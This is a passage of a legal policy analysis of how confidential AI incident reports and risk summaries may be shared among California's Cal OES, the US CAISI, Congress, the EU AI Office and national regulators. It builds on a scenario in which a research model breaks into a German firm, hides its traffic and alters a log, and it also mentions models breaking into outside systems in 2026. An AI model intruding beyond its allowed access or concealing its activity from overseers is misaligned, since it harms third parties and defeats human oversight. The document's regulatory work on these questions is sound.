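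This provision only determines what happens to the exemption after a disclosure, and doesn't give any agency the power to disclose. Supporters of transferring summaries could still cite it as evidence that California expects its agencies to share exempt records in confidence. It is more useful for incident reports. A letter in which the receiving agency accepts these conditions and lists the people authorised to read the report would protect the exemption and help to satisfy the need-to-know rule.

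### If a federal rule replaces reports to California

Reports could pass from the federal government to California, rather than the other way, if the federal government created its own incident-reporting system and Cal OES designated it as a substitute for California's. Under subdivisions (h) to (j) of section 22757.13, the federal standard must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It need not require any report to California. A developer that wants to follow the federal standard instead of California's must declare this to Cal OES.

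Developers would still have to send California the internal-use summaries. A developer that follows the federal standard counts as complying only with "this section", meaning section 22757.13, and the duty to send summaries comes from section 22757.12(d), according to the text kept by AGORA. California could then have the quarterly assessments of a model's risks but no account of what the model did, while a federal agency had that account but not the assessments.

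Cal OES would have to ask that agency for copies, and federal secrecy law would govern whether the agency could share them. Enforcement would also become harder. A developer that breaks a designated federal standard also violates California's law, but the evidence might be in a federal file that the state's Attorney General cannot access.

Cal OES has some leverage because it "may" adopt a designation but doesn't have to. It could wait to do so until the federal agency promises in writing to send copies of reports about California developers. In *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster compares the three state laws and notes that these clauses leave state officials broad discretion. It adds that states have a reason to use the clauses, because avoiding duplicate duties makes a court less likely to find that a future federal law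 has displaced the state regime by implication.

### New York and Illinois

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) calls the laws of California, New York and Illinois "substantially harmonized". The description fits the duties these laws place on companies, but that similarity does not give the three states' agencies a shared pool of reports or the power to send reports to each other.

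Under both of the newer laws, developers file the same report with more than one agency, which reduces the need for agencies to share it. Developers send incident reports to two authorities in Illinois, and they send New York a copy of any report they make under a designated federal rule. Illinois's emergency-management agency must also consult the state's Attorney General when it sets up the reporting mechanism, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

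Duplicate filing has a clear advantage over discretionary transfer because the second authority receives the report without having to know it exists and ask for it. But two offices must then protect the same secrets. In Illinois, duplicate filing does not cover internal-use summaries, so the Attorney General will depend on the emergency agency or the company to see one.

An official in either state who wants to send a report elsewhere needs authority from that state's own law, because California's subdivision (e) does not apply. The official would need to check whether that law names internal-use summaries as well as incident reports, and whether "state agencies" includes those of other states. If the law does not allow the transfer, the developer can still send the other state a copy.

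### California's proposed changes

After AI models broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which he signed on 18 September, called for recommendations on independent audits, a "kill switch", and a definition of critical safety incidents that would include a range of loss-of-control incidents. It did not call for recommendations on sharing between agencies.

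The resulting proposals appeared on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists expanded incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, and state power to order an emergency shutdown. According to *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026), the deadline for reporting incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. The proposals would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

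These changes mostly concern what California receives and how soon, but they could also increase what Cal OES may pass on. With a wider definition of an incident, some facts that now appear only in a summary, if anywhere, would be included in reports that subdivision (e) covers. OpenAI has asked for such a change. Its models broke into Hugging Face in July, which did not trigger SB 53's disclosure rules. The company then proposed covering models still in training or evaluation, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). Its proposed trigger is conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This would cover the German break-in without any argument about the altered log.

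None of this is likely to help in February 2027. California bills usually take effect in the January after they pass (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*), and a faster start requires a two-thirds vote or another exceptional route.

### Federal secrecy and public-records law

Two federal laws matter most once a report reaches a federal agency. The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905) punishes federal employees who disclose companies' secrets, and the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives the public a right to request federal records.

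The Trade Secrets Act protects information about a company's "processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus" as well as its trade secrets, so a report about how a developer runs an internal model would usually be covered. A federal employee who discloses such information without legal authority can face a fine, up to a year in prison, and dismissal. The Act therefore binds a CAISI official considering whether to send something back to California, but not the staff of Cal OES, who are not federal employees.

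The outcome then depends on whether the law authorises the disclosure. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that an agency's regulation can authorise disclosure only if it rests on power that Congress granted. The Act has no express exception for disclosures to other federal agencies. Government lawyers can argue that a transfer for official purposes keeps the secret within the government and is not the kind of leak the Act targets. A cautious official would still identify a statute or regulation that permits the transfer, or get the developer's written consent. Consent is the most useful option because the Act exists largely for the developer's benefit.

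FOIA's fourth exemption lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from a person or company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A report filed through California's confidential portal should easily meet the first condition. But the assurance came from a state, so the federal agency should give its own before accepting the report.

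The word "commercial" is a bigger weakness. In a 2023 case brought by Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the information itself must be commercial, and that it is not enough that releasing it would have commercial consequences. A description of how the developer trains and monitors its research model would probably qualify. A statement that the model broke into a German firm might not, however badly it hurt the developer's reputation. Agencies must also release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. A journalist might therefore obtain the date and outline of the incident from a federal agency after California had refused the same request.

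When the fourth exemption applies, the agency usually must withhold the information, because courts have read the Trade Secrets Act as covering at least the same material. A 1987 executive order also requires agencies to notify the company and let it object before they release information that may be confidential. A report that Cal OES forwards should name the developer's contact person so the federal agency knows whom to notify.

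Sending a CAISI test report to Cal OES carries a different risk, because SB 53's public-records exemption doesn't mention these reports. Cal OES would have to rely on another exemption, such as the one for records that federal law prohibits disclosing, and CAISI would want to know which one before sending the report.

### From CAISI to the security agencies

CAISI works with other federal agencies through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which it launched in November 2024 under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute. The founding members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Institutes of Health. They included the National Security Agency, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and ten national laboratories. Its members jointly develop tests and assess risks in fields such as cybersecurity and nuclear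 and biological weapons.

In joint testing, specialists from another agency, such as the National Security Agency, may help run the test and so see the results before CAISI writes a report. CAISI and the developer should therefore decide who may see the results before testing begins, while the developer can still negotiate. An agreement that names the participating agencies puts CAISI in a much stronger position under the Trade Secrets Act than one that refers only to "government partners".

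The taskforce is an arrangement between agencies, so membership doesn't let an agency share information when a statute or a promise CAISI has made to a developer forbids it. Some of these promises may have statutory force. If CAISI's agreement with a developer is a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract for joint work between a federal laboratory and a company, federal law forbids disclosing the company's confidential commercial information. The law also lets the laboratory protect some of the results from FOIA for up to five years.

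That protection could matter because FOIA's fourth exemption covers information obtained from a person, not information the government generated itself. CAISI's own test scores might not be exempt even when the company's description of its model is. Classification would protect results whose release could damage national security, but it would keep them from any state official without a security clearance.

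A security agency may also use test results in ways that the developer and CAISI did not expect. If a test finds a new way into widely used software, CISA would treat the finding as a warning, but an intelligence agency could see it as a tool. CAISI should therefore state what recipients may do with the results and whether they may pass them on. Cal OES needs the same terms before it sends CAISI an incident report, or it may later discover that several taskforce members have copies. No state agency was among the taskforce's founding members, so TRAINS does not solve the problem of getting federal findings back to California.

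### Requests from Congress

Federal agencies have less room to refuse Congress than to refuse the public. FOIA does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress, so they cannot use its exemption for commercial information to refuse a committee's demand. In a 1980 case involving the manufacturer Owens-Corning Fiberglas, the federal appeals court in Washington allowed the Federal Trade Commission to give companies' trade secrets to congressional committees. It held that courts must presume that committees will handle them responsibly. A formal request from a committee or its chair carries much more weight than a letter from an individual member.

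An agency can ask a committee to read a report in a closed room or to accept a version without technical details, but it cannot easily enforce such terms. The Constitution protects members of Congress from legal action over what they say in debate, so a developer would have little remedy if a member read its report into the record.

California's clause lets Cal OES send incident reports to the federal government and does not exclude Congress. But the office can decline a request, and a subpoena to a state agency would raise difficult constitutional questions. A congressional committee that wanted the February report, the internal-use summary, or the full assessment behind that summary would probably find it easier to demand it from the developer. Cal OES does not have the full assessment.

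### Pending federal bills

Several proposals in Congress would move reporting to the federal government. The pending FRONTIER Act would create a confidential federal channel for incident reports. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critical commentary, the bill would also displace state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and its sponsor's summary lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois among those affected. A draft House bill from June 2026, described in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, would require large developers to disclose catastrophic risks and would bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models.

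OpenAI's blueprint, examined in the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), would write the state laws into federal law, stop states from regulating in the same area, and strengthen CAISI. The case for a single federal regime is mainly about cost. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework will help consumers and industry only if it replaces what he calls a costly and confusing patchwork of state rules.

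A single recipient would reduce uncertainty about which authority holds what, but would not by itself give states access to the reports. If Congress displaced California's reporting duties without authorising the federal recipient to share reports with states, Cal OES would stop receiving its own copies and would have to request federal ones, whose disclosure the Trade Secrets Act restricts. California's federal-equivalence clause leaves the summaries in place, but a federal law that displaced state "transparency" rules could end them.

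Any of these bills could fix this with a short provision that lets the federal recipient send reports to state safety agencies, explicitly covers internal-use summaries as well as incident reports, and protects the copies from state public-records laws. Without such a provision, the bills would determine who receives reports, but states would have to negotiate for access.

### What Cal OES can do with the February documents

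If CAISI asked Cal OES for both documents in April 2027, the answers under current law would differ by document and recipient.

| Possible recipient | Incident report | Internal-use risk summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California Attorney General | Yes | Probably, for a specific investigation |
| CAISI, the FBI or CISA | Yes | Probably not; ask the developer to send it |
| A committee of Congress | Probably, if Cal OES chooses | Probably not; the committee can ask the developer |
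| New York or Illinois | Doubtful under subdivision (e) | Probably not |

Cal OES should send CAISI the incident report. It should first record its view of the four risks and get a letter in which CAISI promises confidentiality, names the people who will read the report and agrees not to pass it to other taskforce members without asking. CAISI may have tested an earlier version of the research model. If so, it could tell whether the model's ability to hide its traffic was new, but it would need the developer's consent or another legal basis to share that finding with Cal OES.

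The summary should stay within California's state government unless the developer agrees to send CAISI a copy. A company that has already reported the break-in has little to gain from refusing, especially if it wants CAISI's cooperation on its next model. If it refuses, Cal OES can still use the cyber centre's powers to warn federal agencies about a specific hacking technique.

The outcome would be worse if the company had decided that the altered log did not qualify as an incident. Cal OES might then have only the summary, the document it is least free to share. A federal agency would have to depend on an employee coming forward or the German firm working out what had attacked it.

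## Passing a report between the EU AI Office and national authorities

In the example, the AI Office may receive an incident report on the break-in by 15 February 2027. The victim is in Germany, so the German authority that enforces the AI Act would want a copy. The German data-protection authority, which probably has the firm's own notice about the stolen staff records, might want one too. EU law is more open to such transfers than California law, because the Act's confidentiality rules expressly preserve exchanges between authorities. But neither German authority has a clear right to receive the report. The Act's duties to share information mostly concern AI systems, meaning products that run on a model, such as a recruitment tool, and nobody has built a product on the research model.

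### What Article 78 requires

Article 78(1) of the EU AI Act imposes a duty of confidentiality on the Commission (and so on the AI Office), market surveillance authorities, the bodies that certify products, and anyone else involved in applying the Act, which would include a contractor who helps to test a model. They must protect five things: intellectual property and trade secrets, the effective implementation of the Act, public and national security, criminal and administrative proceedings, and classified information. A developer that objects to a transfer will usually cite its trade secrets. The AI Office can reply that effective implementation and public security are on the same list, and that both may require it to warn the country where a model did damage.

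Article 78(2) lets authorities request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing the risk of AI systems and exercising their powers. It doesn't distinguish between requests to companies and to other authorities. A German official writing to the AI Office should therefore name the power their authority is using and the parts of the report it needs. The method of entry and the list of copied files might qualify, but a description of how the developer trains its models probably wouldn't. The duty to delete data also applies to each authority separately, so the German authority may have to delete its copy while the AI Office still needs the original.

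Article 78(3) covers information that national authorities exchange in confidence with each other or with the Commission. Nobody may disclose this information without first consulting the national authority it came from "and the deployer" (the body using the system). The paragraph attaches two conditions: police, border, immigration or asylum authorities must be using certain high-risk systems, and disclosure must endanger public and national security. It is unclear whether these conditions apply to the whole duty to consult or only to consulting the deployer. If they apply to the whole duty, an authority holding an ordinary report would not have to consult anyone under this paragraph.

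Article 78(3) requires consultation but not consent, and it protects only information from a national authority. If the AI Office sends Germany a report, the article doesn't expressly require Germany to consult the AI Office before sharing it further, so the AI Office should make consultation a condition in its covering letter.

The rest of Article 78(3) contains special rules for law enforcement. Authorities may not exchange operational data whose disclosure could endanger criminal proceedings. When a police, immigration or asylum authority has developed one of the listed high-risk systems, the technical documentation stays on its premises, and only market surveillance staff with the right security clearance may read it. These rules could apply if a police force built a facial-recognition system on a frontier model, but they do not apply to a developer's own research model.

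Under Article 78(4), these confidentiality rules do not affect the authorities' rights and obligations to exchange information and circulate warnings, including across borders, or any duty to provide information under national criminal law. Article 78 therefore sets conditions on transfers within the EU, but it neither blocks nor authorizes them. As with California's rule on sharing exempt records, an official must find the right or duty to share in another provision.

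### Reports that the developer sends itself

The simplest route is for the developer to send its incident report to the German authorities itself, which avoids a transfer between authorities. Article 55(1)(c) calls for this "as appropriate", but the Act does not explain when it is appropriate, so the developer makes the first judgement. A break-in at a single, identifiable German firm is a very strong case for telling the German authorities. If the developer tells only the AI Office, the Act does not expressly require the Office to forward a report about a model.

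The AI Office can pass on an incident report only if the developer has filed one. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about a security incident called "RubyGems" and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. A national authority that asked only for the incident report would have received nothing, so authorities should ask for any information the AI Office holds about an incident, including correspondence.

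### Requests under Article 75(3)

Article 75(3) comes closest to giving national authorities a right to information about a model. Suppose that in 2028 a German software company sells a tool that ranks job applicants and runs on the developer's commercial model. The Act classes recruitment as a high-risk use. Rejected applicants complain, and the German authority investigates but can't tell whether the fault lies in the tool or the model. The software company does not have the model's test results, and the developer refuses to provide them.

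The German authority can then send the AI Office a reasoned request explaining what it needs and how it has tried to get it, since the Act requires it to have made "all appropriate efforts" first. The AI Office must supply whatever it considers relevant to the tool's compliance without delay and within 30 days. The AI Office might send the relevant evaluation results from the Model Report but leave out the developer's plans for the next six months. Article 78 requires the German authority to protect what it receives.

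The AI Office has considerable discretion because it decides what is relevant. Article 75(3) also uses the procedure in the EU's general market surveillance regulation, which lets an authority refuse a request if the applicant has not shown that it needs the information, or if answering would substantially impair the authority's own work. Even so, this is the only route with a deadline for a national authority to receive information about somebody else's model.

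The procedure is of almost no use for the research model, because the German authority must be investigating a high-risk system and the research model isn't one. The break-in may have violated criminal and data-protection law, but that would not make the model high-risk. The authority could try to ask about the research model while investigating the recruitment tool, but it would have to show a connection. If the developer had made the commercial model by further training the research model, the tendency to hide activity might have carried over, and the AI Office could reasonably consider the February report relevant. If the research model had only helped to design experiments, the connection would probably be too weak.

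In spring 2027, a national authority will also struggle to identify any non-compliance that the AI Office could help it to establish, because the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products such as medical devices.

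### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Omnibus left Article 75(3) unchanged. But the Omnibus reduced the number of cases in which a national authority can use it. Under the earlier version of the *EU AI Act*, the AI Office could supervise a system whose provider had also developed the model. The Office is now the only supervisor of those systems and of systems whose model comes from another company in the same group. It also supervises systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

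There are exceptions for products under EU safety law, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems from police, border authorities and financial institutions. National authorities supervise these, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in its guide *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. Otherwise, Article 75(3) now applies mainly to investigations of companies that build on somebody else's model, like the software company above.

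Article 75(3) is of limited use even where a developer's internal use of its model could be high-risk. If the developer opened an office in Munich and used its own model to rank job applicants there, the same company would have made both the model and the system. From December 2027, the AI Office would therefore supervise that use, and the German authority would have no investigation of its own in which to invoke Article 75(3).

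The German authority could instead use the new Article 75(2a), which lets a national authority with good reason to suspect a breach ask the AI Office to look into it. The AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. If it does act, it must report major developments and the outcome to the national contact point, but "without disclosing any confidential information". The German authority would then learn what the AI Office decided but might never see the evidence.

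Other new provisions provide for more sharing. If a high-risk system is under the AI Office's exclusive supervision, its provider must report serious incidents to the Office, which must promptly pass the relevant information to a national authority. That authority is the one where the provider or its legal representative is located, which may not be where the harm occurred. If a Californian company had its representative in Dublin and its system caused harm in Munich, the AI Office would have to inform the Irish authority. German authorities would depend on the Irish authority or the AI Office to pass on the information.

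When the AI Office appoints outside experts or national investigators to help it monitor these systems, it must share the resulting information with the relevant national authorities. It must also send copies of its requests for information to the authority where the company or its representative is located, so that authority sees the questions but may not see the answers. None of these provisions covers a model that is not part of a system. Lawmakers could close much of this gap by extending the duty to forward incident information so that it also covers models, and by adding the country where the harm occurred as a recipient.

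### Requests and transfers concerning the model itself

The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). A national authority may ask the Commission, under Article 88(2) of the *EU AI Act*, to use its powers over these models where this is necessary and proportionate to help with the authority's own tasks. The German authority could ask the AI Office to investigate the February break-in, but it would have to explain which of its tasks under the Act the research model affects. Article 88(2) sets no deadline and does not entitle the authority to any documents.

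The AI Office can also share a report without being asked. Its best legal basis is the duty of sincere cooperation in the EU treaties, which requires EU institutions and member states to assist each other. In *Zwartveld* (1990), the Court of Justice relied on this duty to order the Commission to give inspection reports to a Dutch judge investigating fraud in the fishing industry. A judge conducting a criminal investigation has a stronger claim than a market surveillance authority, and the Court let the Commission argue that it had compelling reasons to refuse. But the case makes it hard to argue that the AI Office may share reports only when the AI Act specifically says so.

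| Route | What the national authority receives | Use for the research model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's report under Article 55(1)(c) | The incident report, where "appropriate" | Good, if the Act applies and the developer files |
| Request under Article 75(3) | What the AI Office considers relevant, within 30 days | Almost none |
| Request under Article 75(2a) | A reply within four months, then updates without confidential details | None, unless the internal use is itself high-risk |
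| Request under Article 88(2) | Possibly an investigation by the AI Office | Uncertain |
| Voluntary transfer | Whatever the AI Office lawfully sends | Good |

### What the Court of Justice has held about company secrets

Four judgments on competition and financial supervision offer the best guidance on how the AI Office should handle a developer's objections. They interpret other laws, so they apply to the AI Act only by analogy.

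*AKZO Chemie v Commission* (1986) arose from a complaint by ECS, a small British company, that AKZO, a large Dutch chemicals group, was trying to force it out of the market. The Commission gave ECS documents that AKZO considered confidential and informed AKZO only afterwards. The Court annulled the decision to disclose them. It held that the Commission may decide whether a document contains business secrets, but before disclosing it must hear the company, give a reasoned decision and allow the company time to go to court. A complainant may never receive business secrets. If the German engineering firm asked the AI Office for the developer's report, this protection would apply most directly, because the firm is a private party.

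In *SEP v Commission* (1994), the Court extended much of this procedure to transfers between authorities. SEP, a company owned by Dutch electricity producers, bought gas from Norway's Statoil. The Commission demanded the contract during a competition investigation, and SEP feared that the Commission would pass it to the Dutch government. The Dutch state had a large stake in Gasunie, which competed with Statoil to supply SEP. The rules required national officials to keep such documents secret, but the Court did not consider this sufficient protection, because officials who knew Statoil's terms could hardly ignore them when influencing Gasunie's commercial policy.

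The Court held that the protection of business secrets can limit the Commission's duty to send documents to national authorities. If a company raises a relevant objection on this ground, the Commission must decide on it and give the company a chance to go to court before sending the documents. SEP still lost its appeal because the Commission itself was entitled to see the contract.

A frontier developer could cite *SEP* to object if the AI Office planned to send a Model Report to a member state that owned part of a rival AI company. It would have a strong case for withholding a passage on a new model architecture, but a weak one for withholding the date of a break-in. The procedure could also conflict with the 30-day limit in Article 75(3), because litigation takes far longer. The AI Office could avoid much of the delay by sending the undisputed parts first.

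*Spanish Banks* (1992) concerned how information may be used after a transfer. The Commission had obtained information from banks under EU competition law and shared it with the Spanish competition authority, which wanted to use it against the banks in its own proceedings. The Court held that the Spanish authority could not use the information as evidence, because the banks had supplied it for the Commission's procedure. But the authority did not have to suffer "acute amnesia" and could treat the information as a reason to open a case, then collect evidence under its own powers.

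EU lawmakers changed this for competition authorities in 2003, allowing them to exchange confidential information and use it as evidence under certain conditions. The AI Act has no similar general rule for reports on models. Under the Omnibus, information the AI Office collects through its new powers over AI systems can generally be used only for the purposes of the AI Act. A recital also requires the company's agreement before authorities use information from an AI Act case to enforce the EU's rules on online platforms, or the reverse. By analogy, the German data-protection authority could open an inquiry after reading the February report, but should then get its evidence from the developer or the German firm.

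In *Baumeister* (2018), a German investor who had lost money in a fraud asked Germany's financial regulator for its files on the company responsible. The Court held that information in a regulator's files is confidential only if it is not public and releasing it would probably harm the person who supplied it, a third party or the supervisory system. The regulator judges this at the time of the request, whatever label it originally gave the document. Business secrets more than five years old normally lose their protection, unless the company shows that they are still essential to its commercial position.

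*Baumeister* requires the AI Office to examine an incident report passage by passage. If the report describes a break-in that is already public, its date is no longer secret, but a fault that hasn't been fixed may still be secret. Some passages could also remain dangerous long after they lose their commercial value. An evaluation sample with a good answer about building a weapon may be as harmful after six years as when it was written, but the authority would have to protect it on security grounds rather than as a commercial secret.

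The Commission has since adopted a procedure that partly answers Gauci's complaint that Article 78 offers no way to settle disputes over trade secrets. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) covers cases that could lead to fines against developers of general-purpose models. The Commission may require a company to justify each confidentiality claim and supply a redacted version, and may treat the information as non-confidential if the company does not comply. If the Commission rejects a claim, the company has a week to object. The Commission can then issue a reasoned decision, but must wait at least another week before disclosing the information.

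These rules do not specifically govern transfers to national authorities, but the AI Office could use the same timetable for them. That would usually leave enough time to meet a 30-day deadline if the company does not sue. Under the regulation, an accused company also cannot inspect correspondence between the Commission and national authorities, unless the Commission needs to disclose it to prove an infringement. Officials can therefore discuss a report fairly candidly in this correspondence.

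### The AI Board, the Scientific Panel and ENISA

The European Artificial Intelligence Board consists of one representative from each member state. The AI Office attends without a vote and provides the secretariat. The Board advises on enforcing the model rules and gives opinions on "qualified alerts", which are warnings from the Scientific Panel about possible systemic risks. The amended text set out by Osborne Clarke does not give the Board a right to read individual incident reports or Model Reports for any of these tasks. Its members can do most of this work from a summary that does not identify the developer or the fault.

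The Board's subgroup for market surveillance is a better place to discuss a particular case because it brings together the national authorities that might have to act. But sending the February report to all 27 countries would be hard to justify when only Germany has a known victim. The AI Office could describe the technique to the subgroup and send the report only to Germany.

The Scientific Panel is a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. Its members have no automatic access to reports, but they can see much more once they have a specific task. Under the AI Act, the panel can ask the Commission to request information from a developer, and the Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model. These evaluators may get access to the model's weights and source code, and the Commission can make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what they are doing.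 An appointed expert could therefore learn more about a model than any national authority.

These experts must protect the information under Article 78 and the EU treaties' rule on professional secrecy, and the Commission must check their security arrangements before appointing them. Member states can also ask panel members for help with their own enforcement, and may have to pay a fee. If an expert evaluates a model for the AI Office and later advises Germany, the expert may not pass the findings to German authorities, who would have to request them from the AI Office.

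ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is a permanent member of the Act's advisory forum, which also includes industry and civil society. The forum gives general advice and should not receive confidential reports, and membership does not entitle ENISA to them. Access to a model, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5, does not bring access to reports about it either. ENISA may learn of some incidents through cybersecurity law, which requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their digital products. The research model used a stolen password, so that requirement would probably not lead to a report in this case. The AI Office could ask ENISA for technical help, but should send only what ENISA needs for the task.

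### Public-records laws, clearances and staff

Article 78 refers to both Union and national law, so a report's protection depends partly on where the copy is. In Sweden, a document that an authority receives is normally open to the public unless a specific secrecy provision applies. In Germany, the federal freedom of information law allows access to trade secrets only with the company's consent. Both countries must give effect to Article 78, but a journalist's request would start from a different presumption in each, and national courts would hear any dispute first. Before sending a report, the AI Office should ask the recipient which secrecy provision it would rely on.

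EU law provides a partial safeguard. Under the EU's access-to-documents regulation, a member state that receives a request for a document originating from an EU institution must consult that institution unless it is clear whether the document should be released. This would cover an AI Office analysis of the break-in. A developer's report probably does not originate from the AI Office just because the Office forwarded it, so the covering letter should require consultation on the report too.

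Other bodies in the same country may also obtain a copy. The Omnibus amended Article 77 so that bodies protecting fundamental rights can get documents from the market surveillance authority when they need them to carry out their own mandates. The German data-protection authority, for example, might use this to get the February report from the German AI Act authority. The AI Office should assume that at least one other body could have a claim to anything it sends to a national authority.

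An authority may be unable to receive a report because its staff lack security clearance. Apart from the rule for police and migration systems, Article 78 does not set a common clearance level for staff who read reports. If the AI Office classified a report on how a model finds software vulnerabilities, national officials would need approved systems to store it and, if it were classified above the lowest EU level, clearance to read it. A market surveillance authority that mainly inspects consumer products may have few cleared staff. The AI Office could prepare an unclassified version for that authority or work with a national cybersecurity agency, but the agency might then have the details while the authority with powers under the AI Act had only an outline.

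Staffing may delay more transfers than secrecy law does. Judging which parts of a report are dangerous takes the expertise of the 36-person evaluation unit that Stan described. The AI Office also has to read developers' answers to its formal requests, which it began sending on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. For each transfer, staff must also separate out the secrets, hear the developer and perhaps write a decision that can withstand a court challenge.

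The Omnibus gave the AI Office more systems to supervise and more deadlines to meet. It says the office should have adequate resources, but leaves the amount to the normal budget procedure. National authorities have their own shortages. The Act requires them to employ permanent staff who understand AI and cybersecurity, yet the Omnibus notes delays in setting them up. A small authority may be unable to do much with a root-cause analysis even if it receives one promptly.

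### What the AI Office can do with the February report

The AI Office may send the incident report to the German AI Act authority, but no provision clearly requires it to. It should first ask the developer to report directly to Germany, since a break-in at a German firm makes this "appropriate". If the developer refuses, the AI Office can send the report itself, relying on sincere cooperation and Article 78(4), after giving the developer a short period to identify its secrets. It can warn Germany about the technique immediately if the warning contains no business secrets.

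The first copy should include the date, the stolen password, the copied files and enough technical detail for Germany to recognise similar attacks. It can leave out the developer's training methods and any faults the developer has not yet fixed. The covering letter should limit use to the German authority's tasks under the AI Act and require consultation before the report is shared further. The AI Office could separately tell the data-protection authority that the intruder was an AI model and name the developer, so that the authority can connect the incident with the firm's notice and make its own inquiries. If the developer claims that even these facts are business secrets, the AI Office should hear its objections before disclosing them, under *AKZO* and *SEP*.

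The AI Office would find it harder to share a statement of the risks from internal use, even if it had one, because the German authority has no obvious task that requires the statement as long as no high-risk product runs on the model. If the developer maintains that the AI Act does not cover the model and files nothing in Europe, the AI Office may have no report to pass on. Cal OES would then have the incident report, but California's transfer clause does not include foreign authorities.

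## Passing a report from the EU to another country, and the arrangement this requires

Suppose the developer reports the break-in to the AI Office on 15 February 2027. Three bodies outside the EU might want a copy. CAISI could compare it with the results of any test it ran on an earlier version of the model. Cal OES will get its own report ten days later and might want to check that the company gave both authorities the same account. UK AISI may have no information about the incident. Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office send confidential information abroad, but only under conditions that none of the three clearly meets.

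### The conditions in Article 78(5)

The paragraph allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries", meaning countries outside the EU. The exchange must be necessary and comply with international and trade agreements. The EU side must also have made a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. The AI Office may refuse the exchange even if these conditions are met.

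"Necessary" is a looser test than the "strictly necessary" test for data requests under Article 78(2), and the Act does not specify whose task the exchange must be necessary for. In the example, the AI Office could argue that it cannot check the developer's account without American help because the engineers, servers and logs are all in California. It would struggle to justify sending the report to a country with no connection to the company, the victim or the technique.

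The condition on trade agreements will rarely matter. For instance, the agreement between the EU and the UK stops either side, with some exceptions, from requiring the other's companies to hand over source code. Such a clause limits what authorities can demand from companies, and an incident report would seldom contain source code anyway.

The word "adequate" could cause more argument. In *Schrems* (2015), on sending personal data to the United States, the Court of Justice held that an "adequate" level of protection meant one essentially equivalent to the EU's own. A developer could argue for the same standard here, but its argument would be weaker because the Court relied on fundamental rights to privacy and data protection. EU lawmakers have also written "at least equivalent" into other laws when they wanted that test for business information. The Act has no procedure for approving a foreign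 authority's safeguards, so the AI Office would have to decide whether they are adequate and defend its decision. The ordinary rules on sending personal data abroad also apply, which is a good reason to remove the names of the German firm's staff.

Only confidential information needs an arrangement. If the German firm announced the break-in, the AI Office could discuss the published facts with anyone, and it could send a general warning about the technique. Article 78(4) preserves cross-border warnings, and "cross-border" might include the EU's outer borders. But if that reading let the AI Office put company secrets into a warning, Article 78(5)'s requirement for an arrangement would have little effect.

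Member states can conclude arrangements too. Germany could sign one with the UK before the Commission does. It would still have to consult before sharing a report from the AI Office under that arrangement if the covering letter required it.

### Whether testing institutes and state agencies qualify

The Act does not define "regulatory authority". The term normally means a body that makes or enforces rules, and CAISI and UK AISI do neither.

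The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 law on the security of digital products, supports this narrow reading. Its very similar paragraph covers "relevant authorities of third countries", in the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. EU lawmakers adopted both acts in the same year, so a court could infer that they chose the narrower word for AI on purpose. The difference could also be an accident of drafting. The Cyber Resilience Act also uses "sensitive" information where the AI Act uses "confidential", and that difference is unlikely to matter much.

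A broader reading has some merit, because countries organise AI oversight differently and cooperation would suffer if the AI Office could share information only with bodies built like itself. US regulations use a test of this kind for medicines. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may share companies' confidential commercial information with foreign officials who perform "counterpart functions", according to the text on FindLaw. CAISI and the AI Office's technical staff evaluate many of the same models, so CAISI might pass that test. But the AI Act does not contain it, so the AI Office would take a legal risk with companies' confidential information if it relied on it.

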